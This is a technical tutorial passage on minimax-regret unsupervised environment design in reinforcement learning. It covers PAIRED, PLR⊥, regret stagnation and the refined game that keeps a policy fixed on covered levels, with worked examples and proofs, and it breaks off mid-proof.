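# Keeping a trained policy fixed on covered environments while improving it on the rest: constrained two-player games

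## Training against an adversary that picks the environments, and why learning can stall

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. An agent that does well in one environment often fails in another that differs only slightly, so researchers train on many variants, which have to be chosen somehow. The simplest method is to choose them at random, which the field calls domain randomisation. But blocks scattered at random over a grid almost never form a proper maze, so the agent hardly ever practises in one. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem of choosing variants automatically "unsupervised environment design" and proposed a contest as the solution. An adversary picks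 environments in which the agent falls far short of what was achievable, and the agent trains on those. If the contest settles down, the agent has a guarantee about its worst case, but it may have stopped learning while it still had a good deal to learn.

### Levels, policies and regret

A level is one environment from a family whose members share actions, observations and reward function. In a family of mazes, the level fixes the positions of the walls, the start and the goal, while movement works the same way in all of them. Formally, a parameter $\theta$ picks out the level, and the family is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of its surroundings, such as the few squares in front of it. The agent is also not told which level it is in, so two levels can look the same to it for a while, sometimes until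 the difference matters.

A single observation may not be enough to identify the situation, so the agent relies on memory. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each trajectory to action probabilities. A policy can therefore treat two levels differently only once their trajectories differ.

The return of a policy on a level is the reward that it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

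$$U_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Regret compares this return with the best that any policy could get on the same level. In the notation of Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*,

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^\star_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)$$

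where $\pi^\star_\theta$ is an optimal policy for level $\theta$. This comparison policy only has to be good on $\theta$. It may head straight for the goal as if it knew where the goal was, which is a luxury that a policy for the whole family does not have.

### The game and its guarantee

The adversary chooses a probability distribution $\Lambda$ over levels to maximise the policy's regret, and the agent tries to minimise that regret, so the game is zero-sum. On a fixed distribution of levels, the agent can minimise regret by maximising return as usual, because the best achievable return on each level does not depend on the policy being trained.

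A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The support of $\Lambda$ is the set of levels to which the adversary gives a probability above zero. At equilibrium all the levels in the support have the same regret, and no level outside it has more; otherwise the adversary would gain by moving probability. If the family of levels is finite, an equilibrium exists, and the agent's half of it is a minimax regret policy, one whose highest regret over all levels is as low as any policy can make it:

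$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\,\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$$

The guarantee follows at once. For every level $\vartheta$ in the family $\Theta$,

$$\text{Regret}_\vartheta(\pi_{\text{MMR}}) \;\le\; W, \qquad W = \min_{\pi'}\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')$$

So the policy's shortfall is at most $W$ on every level in the family. The theorem gives no tighter bound on levels where a policy could have a much smaller shortfall.

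Training never finds an exact equilibrium, but a close approximation is nearly as good. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows for finite families that if the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply and the adversary is within $\delta$ of its own, the policy's worst-case regret exceeds the optimum by at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. No theorem guarantees that training reaches even an approximate equilibrium of this kind.

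Minimax regret, which goes back to Leonard Savage, gives the adversary no reward for building impossible levels. Regret is the difference between the optimal policy's return and the agent's, and it is zero when both fail. Under maximin, an older rule associated with Abraham Wald, the adversary instead pushes the agent's return as low as possible, so its best move is an impossible level. In a maze family it walls off the goal, every policy scores zero, and the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues saw this effect with a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary could push. Once they lifted the limits on the adversary's strength, an adversary that minimised return drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

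Maximin can also pick the wrong policy, as a small example from Dennis and colleagues shows. A useless policy returns 0 on each of two levels, and a capable one returns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin picks the useless policy because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret picks the capable one, because its worst regret is 1 and the useless policy's is 100. They generalize this in a theorem. Suppose outcomes divide into successes and failures, with a gap between the two groups wider than the spread within either. If some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then so does a minimax regret policy. The existence of such a single policy is a strong assumption, because partial observation can rule it out.

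Regret also has an advantage over average return, the usual target of reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to that corner gets an almost perfect average return. An adversary that maximises regret will find the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and keep presenting them until the mouse goes for the cheese.

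### How the adversary finds its levels

In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), an algorithm by Dennis and colleagues, the adversary is a neural network that builds each level on an empty grid, placing the agent first, then the goal, then one block per step. Two agents play the finished level several times: the protagonist, which is the policy that the designers want to train, and the antagonist. Regret is estimated as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist train to raise this estimate, and the protagonist trains to lower it. If the goal is walled off, neither agent gets any reward, so the adversary gets none either. If quick solutions are rewarded more than slow ones, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not, so the levels get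 harder as the protagonist improves. On a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had trained on, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return and none for agents trained on random levels. The adversary is hard to train. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out that in the maze family it must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. They found that its designs tended to narrow to a few types, and that in a car-racing family the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never recovered.

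Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR⊥, does not use a learned designer. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) generate levels at random and keep a buffer of those with the highest estimated regret. Each round, the algorithm randomly chooses whether the agent plays a fresh level or one from the buffer. If the level is fresh, the algorithm scores it and adds it to the buffer if the score is high enough. If the level comes from the buffer, the agent learns from it and the algorithm updates its score. The agent never learns from fresh levels, because training on random levels pulls the policy towards typical levels and away from the worst case. Suppose a share $p$ of training comes from a regret-maximising teacher and the rest from a random one, and returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$. Jiang and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret at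 equilibrium is then within $2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$ of the optimum, and that for some families the loss is of that order. The loss disappears when $p = 1$. In car racing, PLR⊥ beat the original PLR on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, although it had learned from only half the data.

Both algorithms have to estimate regret, because the true figure requires the optimal policy for each level, and anyone who had those policies would hardly need to train. One can train a separate policy to convergence on every level that needs a score. An algorithm named FARR does this, at a heavy cost wherever convergence takes many interactions with the environment, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. PLR⊥ uses cheaper stand-ins, which draw on the agent's own running prediction $V(s_t)$ of the return still to come. Positive value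 loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big)$$

where $\delta_k$ measures how much better step $k$ turned out than the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly later steps lose weight. The formula averages the pleasant surprises and discards the unpleasant ones. The idea is that an agent which sometimes beats its own forecast has room to improve. Maximum Monte Carlo replaces the forecast's target with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

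$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big)$$

This removes some of the bias, since the target no longer depends on what the agent happens to do at present.

Neither formula works well on a level that the agent always fails. The agent never does better than expected there and has no high return on record, so both scores stay near zero even when the true regret is large. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, find that in practice both measures favour levels that the agent already solves often. Their replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage, scores a level by how far the agent ends up below the best return that seemed within reach during a run. On impossible levels that estimate of the best return can be too high, so they set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved, which again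 hides some hard but solvable levels.

### Two mazes that look the same

Better estimates of regret would not fix the stall, which is clearest when the adversary knows regret exactly. Beukman and colleagues give an example with two T-mazes, which are corridors that end in a junction. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent sees the same thing in both until it has turned. A correct turn earns +1 and a wrong turn −1.

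Suppose the policy turns left with probability $q$ and there is no discounting. In the left T-maze its return is $q-(1-q)=2q-1$. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is $2-2q$. In the right T-maze its regret is $2q$. Lowering one regret raises the other, so the policy minimises the larger of the two by choosing $q=\tfrac12$, where both equal 1. The adversary must use the two T-mazes equally often, because otherwise the policy could lower its average regret by favouring the more common side.

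The remaining regret is irreducible, meaning that no single policy can remove it, because levels that need different actions look the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise by splitting the regret on any distribution of levels into two parts. The first is the gap between the policy's return and the return of the best single policy for that distribution. The second is the regret that this best policy still has. On an even mixture of the two T-mazes, the first part is zero whatever $q$ is, because every policy averages a return of zero. All of the 1.0 regret is therefore irreducible, and training on these levels cannot improve the score.

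Suppose the family also includes ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal pays 0.9 and failing pays nothing, so regret is at most 0.9. Suppose also that one policy could solve all of these mazes, and that they look nothing like T-mazes, so the agent's behavior in them doesn't affect what it does at the junction. Three policies then have the following regrets.

| Policy | Left T-maze | Right T-maze | Ordinary mazes | Worst case |
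|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin at the junction, solves every maze | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flips a coin at the junction, solves no maze | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Always turns left, solves every maze | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The first policy is clearly better than the second, but their worst cases are equal and both are minimax regret policies. Both are also in equilibrium with an adversary that plays each T-maze half the time. That adversary has no reason to pick an ordinary maze, because the regret there is at most 0.9, while a T-maze guarantees 1.0.

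Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The game does not favor any one minimax regret policy over another, so chance and the network's starting weights determine which one training reaches. After that, the adversary's distribution stops changing, so the agent gets no practice on levels outside the support and does not improve on them. In the T-mazes, regret stays high throughout training even though the agent has nothing to learn there, so high regret is misleading as a sign that the agent has something to learn.

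Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound how far the return of a minimax regret policy can fall below the best available return on a given distribution of levels. In the partially observed case, the bound includes an extra term, $W$ minus the irreducible regret of that distribution. For the ordinary mazes, this term is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. The highest possible return in those mazes is 0.9, so the bound allows complete failure in every one of them. They cite Beukman and colleagues' proposed refinement, a further game with a constraint on the policy, as a way to close this gap in the guarantee.

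Beukman and colleagues report that this kind of stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Irreducible regret does not arise where one policy can do well on every level. They add that crude estimates of regret make the problem milder, because an adversary using them is less reliable at picking the levels where regret cannot be reduced. But one such estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, does not reduce the problem at all in the T-mazes.

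After a few visits, the agent's best return so far in each T-maze is +1 and its forecast at the junction is 0, so the score is 1.0, the same as the true regret. In an ordinary maze that the agent has never solved, the best return so far is 0 and the forecast is near 0, so the score is about 0 even though the true regret is 0.9. The adversary therefore favours the T-mazes even more strongly under this faulty measure than it would under true regret.

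Once the agent can learn nothing more from the T-mazes, moving it on to the ordinary mazes can undo the coin flip it learned at the junction. A single network usually produces the behaviour in both, and after the move nothing in training preserves the coin flip. If training on mazes shifts the junction behaviour to 80% left turns, regret in the right T-maze rises from 1.0 to 1.6, and the guarantee from the first game no longer holds. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. The training method therefore has to keep improving the policy on the levels that the adversary never picks, without giving up what the policy has already secured on the levels that the adversary did pick.

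## One round of the constrained game

Beukman and colleagues' remedy starts from a policy $\pi$ and a set $\Theta'$ of covered levels. Usually $\pi$ is the minimax regret policy from the first game, and $\Theta'$ is the support of the adversary it faced. The two players then play a second game, called the refined minimax regret game (refined game for short), with one new rule for each player. The policy must act exactly as $\pi$ does in any situation it could reach on a covered level, and the adversary may pick only uncovered levels.

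In the family of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, the two T-mazes are covered, so the policy must keep flipping a coin at the junction and the adversary can offer only ordinary mazes. A policy that solves none of the ordinary mazes has a regret of 0.9 on them, so the adversary now gains by picking them and the policy gains by learning to solve them. At equilibrium, the policy solves every ordinary maze and still flips a coin in the T-mazes.

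### The rules

A trajectory is realisable under $\pi$ and $\Theta'$ if it has some chance of occurring when $\pi$ acts on some level in $\Theta'$. The set of all such trajectories is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta')=\{\tau : \Pr(\tau\mid\pi,\theta)>0\ \text{for some}\ \theta\in\Theta'\}$$

The set depends on both the policy and the levels. A policy that flips a coin at the junction can realise both turns, while one that always turns left never realises a trajectory with a right turn. A trajectory's likelihood doesn't matter, so one that occurs once in a million runs still belongs to the set.

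In the refined game, the agent may choose any policy of the form

$$\pi'(a\mid\tau)=\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid\tau) & \text{if } \tau\in\mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta')\\ \bar\pi(a\mid\tau) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is arbitrary. The adversary chooses levels from $\Theta\setminus\Theta'$, the levels that are not covered, and may randomise among them. Its payoff is $\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')$, which the agent tries to minimise.

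This regret is defined as before, so the comparison policy does not have to obey the constraint. In the refined game, a level can therefore have regret that the agent cannot remove.

The game needs both rules. If the adversary could still pick T-mazes, it would go straight back to them. If the policy could change its behavior at the junction, always turning left would do as well in the second game as flipping a coin, because the adversary could no longer pick a T-maze where turning left fails.

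### Why the constraint attaches to trajectories

The agent is not told which level it is in, so no policy could follow a simpler rule that required the old behaviour on covered levels and allowed anything on the others. If an uncovered level opens with the same view as a covered one, the agent has to act there as it did before, at least for a while.

While the trajectory so far is realisable, the new policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as the old one, so its choice of action cannot take the trajectory out of the realisable set. The trajectory leaves the set only when the policy receives an observation that no covered level could have produced after the same history. If even one covered level could have produced it, the policy must keep matching the old one. Once the trajectory has left the set, it never returns, because every opening part of a realisable trajectory is itself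 realisable, so the policy is unconstrained from that step on.

The constraint can thus freeze the policy in only part of a level. Suppose the family also has a maze that begins with the same corridor and junction as the T-mazes. A left turn leads to a passage with the goal, worth 0.9, at its end, and a right turn leads to a closed room with no way back. At the junction, the agent must still turn left or right with equal probability. After a left turn, it sees a passage that neither T-maze contains, and from there it can learn the way to the goal. It will then reach the goal half the time, for a return of 0.45 and a regret of 0.45. Always turning left would remove this regret but cause a regret of 2.0 in the right T-maze.

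Beukman and colleagues examined two ways to loosen the constraint by letting the agent reconsider its behaviour at every trajectory, covered or not, based on what it has seen. They found a counterexample to each.

Their more instructive example is a $100 bet on which of two levels, A or B, the agent is in. Before betting, the agent has only one possible move, which takes it to room $a$ 99% of the time in level A and to room $b$ 99% of the time in level B. An agent that bets on A in room $a$ and on B in room $b$ wins 99 times in 100, so it expects to gain $98 on either level. An agent that knew the level would gain $100, so the regret is $2 on both levels, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

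Suppose the agent recomputes its minimax regret policy once it is in room $a$, counting regret only from that point. Both levels are still possible, and a right bet has a regret of 0 and a wrong one a regret of 200, so the safest choice is to flip a coin, with a regret of 100 either way. The same reasoning applies in room $b$. If the agent follows it in both rooms, its regret in the whole game is 100, up from 2. The new calculation leaves out how rarely level B leads to room $a$, which is what made the original bet safe. This cannot happen in the refined game, because the adversary must use both levels to keep the regret at 2. Both levels are therefore covered, both rooms are realisable, and the agent's bets stay as they were.

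The other way is to count regret from the start of the level, but to require at each trajectory that the policy minimise its worst-case regret over the levels that remain possible. Sometimes no policy can satisfy this. For example, two levels might look the same at first but need different first actions, and look different from the second observation on. After the second observation only one level remains possible, so the policy meets the requirement only if its first action was the best one for that level. It can't do this for both levels, because the agent has to choose its first action before it can tell them apart.

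### What the policy keeps and what it can gain

Beukman and colleagues prove two properties of the refined game. Let $\pi'$ be the policy and $\Lambda'$ the adversary's distribution at a Nash equilibrium of the game. Then

$$\text{(a)}\quad \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')=\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta'$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad \max_{\theta\in\Theta\setminus\Theta'}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta\setminus\Theta'}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$$

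So regret on each covered level stays the same, and the worst regret on the remaining levels does not rise. The theorem holds for any starting policy and any set of covered levels, so $\pi$ need not be a minimax regret policy. If it is, $\pi'$ is too, because the highest regret over the whole family has not risen.

Part (a) follows from the probability of a trajectory on a covered level $\theta$, which is a product of two kinds of factor:

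$$\Pr(\tau_t\mid\pi',\theta)=\Pr(o_0\mid\theta)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\pi'(a_k\mid\tau_k)\,\Pr(o_{k+1}\mid\tau_k,a_k,\theta)$$

The level determines the probabilities of the observations $o$, and the policy determines those of the actions $a$. The first observation on a covered level $\theta$ is realisable, so $\pi'$ acts there as $\pi$ would. The next observation follows an action that $\pi$ might have taken on the same level, so the longer trajectory is also realisable, and the same argument applies at every later step. Both policies therefore produce the same distribution of trajectories and rewards on $\theta$, and so have the same return. The best achievable return on $\theta$ is also unchanged, so the regret is the same for both policies.

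This argument does not use the equilibrium, so part (a) holds for every policy that satisfies the constraint, even if training stops halfway through the second game.

Part (b) does need the equilibrium, together with the fact that $\pi$ obeys its own constraint and so remains available to the agent. The argument is a chain of three comparisons, with every maximum taken over the uncovered levels:

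$$\max_{\theta}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda'}[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')]\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda'}[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)]\le\max_{\theta}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$$

The equality holds because at equilibrium the adversary plays only levels where the regret of $\pi'$ is highest. The middle step holds because $\pi'$ is the agent's best reply to $\Lambda'$, and the agent could have replied with $\pi$. The last step holds because an average cannot exceed a maximum. With an approximate equilibrium, the first two steps hold only up to an error, so the new worst case can exceed the old one by a corresponding amount.

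An equilibrium exists whenever the family of levels and the set of trajectories are finite. The frozen actions involve no decision, so we can treat them as part of the environment, like the roll of a die. This leaves an ordinary finite zero-sum game over the trajectories where the agent is free to choose its actions.

### A worked example with six levels

Beukman and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand. It has six levels, and in each one the agent sees one observation, chooses action A or B, receives a reward and is done. In the version discussed here, the levels are paired, and the two levels in each pair share an observation, labelled $x$, $y$ or $z$ below. The last column gives the regret of a policy that plays A with probability $p$ on that observation.

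| Level | Observation | Reward for A | Reward for B | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | $x$ | −0.1 | +0.1 | $0.2p$ |
| $\theta_2$ | $x$ | +0.7 | −0.7 | $1.4(1-p)$ |
| $\theta_3$ | $y$ | −0.7 | +0.7 | $1.4p$ |
| $\theta_4$ | $y$ | +0.1 | −0.1 | $0.2(1-p)$ |
| $\theta_5$ | $z$ | −1.0 | +1.0 | $2p$ |
| $\theta_6$ | $z$ | +1.0 | −1.0 | $2(1-p)$ |

Each regret is the probability of the wrong action times the difference between the two rewards. In $\theta_2$, for example, the wrong action is B, which has probability $1-p$ and a reward $0.7-(-0.7)=1.4$ lower than the right action's, so the regret is $1.4(1-p)$.

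The pair on $z$ is the T-maze problem again, so the policy does best there with $p=\tfrac12$, where both regrets are 1.0. No policy can therefore have a worst-case regret below 1.0, and a policy with $p=\tfrac12$ on $z$ achieves 1.0 as long as its regrets on $x$ and $y$ are at most 1.0. On $x$ this requires $1.4(1-p)\le 1$, so any $p\ge\tfrac27$ (about 0.29) works. On $y$ any $p\le\tfrac57$ (about 0.71) works.

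The first adversary plays $\theta_5$ and $\theta_6$ half the time each and never plays the other four levels. It cannot include $\theta_2$ at equilibrium, even when the policy is so bad on $x$ that $\theta_2$ also has a regret of 1.0. If it did, $\theta_2$ would be the only level in play that produces observation $x$, so the policy would play A there and reduce the regret on $\theta_2$ to zero.

So $\theta_5$ and $\theta_6$ are covered, and $z$ is the only observation where the policy is frozen. The second adversary chooses among the other four levels. On $x$ the policy minimises the larger of $0.2p$ and $1.4(1-p)$, which means setting them equal:

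$$0.2p=1.4(1-p)\;\Rightarrow\;1.6p=1.4\;\Rightarrow\;p=0.875$$

Both regrets are then $0.2\times0.875=1.4\times0.125=0.175$. On $y$ the actions swap roles, so the policy plays A with probability 0.125 and both regrets are again 0.175.

The adversary can prevent the policy from doing better than this figure by playing $\theta_1$ seven times as often as $\theta_2$. At that ratio, the low-stakes level comes up often enough to offset the larger loss on the high-stakes one, so A and B are equally good replies. The remaining 0.175 is irreducible because no single policy has a lower average regret on this mixture.

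The next table compares the outcome of the second round with three policies that the first round might have produced. All four policies flip a coin on $z$, and the three first-round policies differ in their probability of A on $x$ and $y$.

| Level | $\tfrac27$ on $x$, $\tfrac57$ on $y$ | $\tfrac12$ on both | 1 on $x$, 0 on $y$ | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0.057 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
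| $\theta_2$ | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 |
| $\theta_3$ | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 |
| $\theta_4$ | 0.057 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| $\theta_5$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $\theta_6$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bottom two rows illustrate part (a) of the theorem. In the top four rows, the highest regret falls from 1.0, 0.7 or 0.2 to 0.175, as part (b) allows. The possible improvement depends on which policy the first round happened to produce.

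The third policy lowers the worst regret on the uncovered levels only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.175, while raising regret in $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ from 0 to 0.175. Part (b) limits only the maximum regret, so regret on individual levels can still rise. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ occurred equally often in use, the average return on $x$ would fall from 0.3 to 0.225. Minimising the worst case commonly has this drawback, and the second round repeats it on the levels where the policy is free to change.

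### Uncovered levels that the agent cannot tell apart from covered ones

In the six-level game, the covered pair shares its observation, $z$, with no other level. Suppose we add a seventh level, $\theta_7$, which also shows $z$ and gives a reward of +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. The first round has the same result as before, because a coin flip has a regret of only 0.3 in $\theta_7$ and the first adversary gets more from $\theta_5$ and $\theta_6$. In the second round $\theta_7$ is uncovered, so the adversary may pick it, but the policy must keep flipping its coin there because the level shows $z$. The adversary can therefore get a regret of 0.3 every time, and the agent cannot reduce it.

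The worst regret on the uncovered levels is now 0.3. A policy that ignored the covered levels could reduce it to 0.175 by always playing A on $z$, but its regret in $\theta_5$ would be 2.0. Beukman and colleagues state that, in general, the solution has the lowest worst-case regret among policies that obey the constraint, but a policy that does not obey it may do better on the uncovered levels.

Learning can also stall a second time. Since $\theta_7$ guarantees the adversary 0.3 and the policy can keep every other uncovered level below that, the adversary has no incentive to pick another level. On $x$ the policy then only needs $1.4(1-p)\le0.3$, which any $p$ above about 0.79 satisfies, so the game gives it no incentive to raise $p$ further towards 0.875. Another round, with $\theta_7$ also covered, would restore that incentive.

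Levels of this kind are easy to produce by accident. In the mazes Beukman and colleagues built for their experiments, the T-mazes have randomly drawn borders, so many distinct T-mazes play identically. If the first adversary's support contains only two of them, a third is still uncovered, with a regret of 1.0 that the agent cannot lower. A second adversary that follows the definition exactly would pick it and make no progress. Their training algorithm discards candidate levels that overlap completely with covered ones, but the definition of the game does not exclude them.

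The constraint can also preserve a choice made by chance in the first round. Suppose that on $z$ the agent has a third option, to pass, which scores 0 in $\theta_5$ and $\theta_6$ and −0.3 in $\theta_7$. Passing has a regret of 1.0 in both covered levels, the same as the coin flip, so the two are equally good in the first game. In $\theta_7$, passing has a regret of 0.6 and the coin flip 0.3. If the first round ends with a policy that passes, the refined game keeps it passing, although switching to the coin flip would not change its regret on the covered levels. A constraint on performance, which holds the score on covered levels but leaves the actions free, would permit the switch. Beukman and colleagues suggest this kind of constraint for future work.

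## Repeating the game until every environment is covered

The solution of one refined game can be the starting point of the next, because the game can begin from any policy and any set of covered levels. Beukman and colleagues build a sequence in this way. Round 1 is the ordinary minimax regret game, which ends with a policy $\pi_1$ and an adversary $\Lambda_1$ in equilibrium. Before each later round $i$, the levels that the last adversary used join the covered set, which is then

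$$\Theta'_i=\bigcup_{j=1}^{i-1}\text{Supp}(\Lambda_j)$$

The players solve the refined game in which $\pi_{i-1}$ is the policy to preserve, and the solution is $\pi_i$ and $\Lambda_i$.

With the extra level $\theta_7$, the six-level game can finish in three rounds. This level shows the same observation $z$ as $\theta_5$ and $\theta_6$ but has lower stakes.

| Round | Already covered | Adversary plays | Worst regret on levels not yet covered, after the round |
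|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $\theta_5,\theta_6$ | 1.0 |
| 2 | $\theta_5,\theta_6$ | $\theta_7$ | 0.3 |
| 3 | $\theta_5,\theta_6,\theta_7$ | $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ | 0.175 |

Once $\theta_7$ is covered, the third adversary has to choose a different environment, and the policy improves on $x$ and $y$ as far as the worst case allows.

### What each round preserves

Beukman and colleagues' refinement theorem has three parts, which hold for every round $i$ (from the second on, in the case of b):

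$$\text{(a)}\quad \pi_i\ \text{is a minimax regret policy}$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad \max_{\theta\in\Theta\setminus\Theta'_i}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_i)\le\max_{\theta\in\Theta\setminus\Theta'_i}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_{i-1})$$

$$\text{(c)}\quad \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_i)=\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_j)\ \text{ for } j<i \text{ and } \theta\in\text{Supp}(\Lambda_j)$$

The proof is by induction, applying the one-round theorem in each round. For part (a), $\pi_1$ is a minimax regret policy by definition. Suppose $\pi_{i-1}$ is one too, so its regret is at most $W$ on every level. On covered levels $\pi_i$ has the same regret as $\pi_{i-1}$, and its maximum regret on the other levels is at most that of $\pi_{i-1}$. So the regret of $\pi_i$ is also at most $W$ on every level. Part (b) is the one-round theorem applied to round $i$. Part (c) holds because round $j+1$ preserves the regret on $\text{Supp}(\Lambda_j)$,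 and those levels stay covered in every later round.

The figures in the last column of the table cannot rise from one round to the next, because part (b) rules out an increase on the remaining levels and the set of remaining levels only shrinks.

If a round reaches only an approximate equilibrium, it can raise the worst-case regret by the size of its error. These errors can add up because each round starts from the previous round's result. Ten rounds with an error of 0.01 each could end with a worst-case regret 0.1 above $W$.

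### Where the sequence ends

Refinement ends when every level has been in the support of some adversary. Beukman and colleagues call the resulting policy a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy, or BLP policy. In a finite family such a policy always exists, because each refined game has an equilibrium and each adversary covers at least one new level. The sequence therefore takes at most $|\Theta|$ rounds, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of levels.

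The sequence can come close to that bound even if the policy stops changing after the first round. Take $\theta_5$ and $\theta_6$, and add a hundred more levels that show $z$. In each added level, A earns a small amount and B loses the same amount. This amount differs between levels and is never above 0.1. The first round fixes the coin flip on $z$, so the agent has no freedom in later rounds. Each later adversary picks the remaining level with the highest stake, so the sequence runs for 101 rounds on 102 levels.

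A round may also have several equilibria, and sometimes the choice among them affects only the number of rounds. In the six-level game without $\theta_7$, the second adversary may play the pair on $x$, the pair on $y$, or both pairs. If it plays only one pair, a third round is needed to cover the other. The policy is the same in all three cases because keeping every regret at or below 0.175 already fixes the policy's probabilities on both observations.

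In other games, the choice of equilibrium changes the policy permanently. If the first round ends with a policy that takes the option to pass on $z$, every later policy passes too. The result is still a BLP policy, but a policy that flips a coin does better on $\theta_7$ and can do equally well on every other level. So another policy may do at least as well as a BLP policy on every level and better on some. Beukman and colleagues mention leximin regret as a possible further refinement, which breaks ties by the second-worst level, then the third-worst, and so on.

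### Beliefs about the level

The word "Bayesian" in the name comes from game theory, where Nash equilibrium has long had a defect similar to the stall in training. A Nash equilibrium restricts a player only in situations that actually arise, which is why a policy that fails every ordinary maze could be in equilibrium in the first game.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is one remedy. It pairs each strategy with beliefs, which are probabilities for whatever the player cannot see. Here the hidden fact is the level, so at each trajectory $\tau$ the agent has a belief about which of the levels that could have produced $\tau$ it is in. The strategy and the beliefs must satisfy two conditions. From every trajectory onwards, the policy must get the highest expected return available under its belief. And wherever a trajectory has a positive probability, the belief must follow from Bayes' rule:

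$$P(\theta\mid\tau)=\frac{\Lambda(\theta)\,\Pr(\tau\mid\pi,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\Lambda(\theta')\,\Pr(\tau\mid\pi,\theta')}$$

The agent's own action probabilities appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel. Only the likelihood of the observations under each level shifts the belief.

If a trajectory has probability zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the basic version of the concept permits any belief. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, note that this freedom has led to a vast literature of refinements. Sequential equilibrium, due to David Kreps and Robert Wilson, is stricter. It considers players who make every possible move with at least some tiny probability, by mistake if not by choice, so that Bayes' rule applies everywhere. The beliefs must be the limit of those Bayes' rule gives as the mistakes become rarer.

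Beukman and colleagues prove that a BLP policy acts consistently with a perfect Bayesian policy on every trajectory it can realise on any level of the family. Their proof deals separately with trajectories the policy reaches in the first round, those it first reaches in a later round, and those it never reaches.

### Trajectories reached in the first round

For these trajectories the prior is $\Lambda_1$. Beukman and colleagues start from the fact that every level in the support of $\Lambda_1$ has the same regret, $W$, so the policy's expected regret is $W$ under any belief confined to those levels. They conclude that if another policy had lower expected regret under the belief at $\tau$, it would also have lower expected regret under $\Lambda_1$, which is impossible at equilibrium.

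This step does not follow as written. The two levels from earlier, which need different first actions but look the same until the second observation, are a counterexample. After that observation, the agent knows which level it is in. A policy that always starts with the right action for that level has zero regret there, so it beats the equilibrium policy under the current belief. But it does badly on the other level and gains nothing on average under $\Lambda_1$.

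The conclusion is still correct, but the argument needs two restrictions. The belief must be the one that Bayes' rule yields from $\Lambda_1$, not just any distribution over the same levels, and the rival policy may differ from the old one only from $\tau$ onwards. Let $\pi'$ be the BLP policy and $\tilde\pi$ such a rival, and let $V_\tau$ be the expected return from $\tau$ onwards under the Bayesian belief. Then

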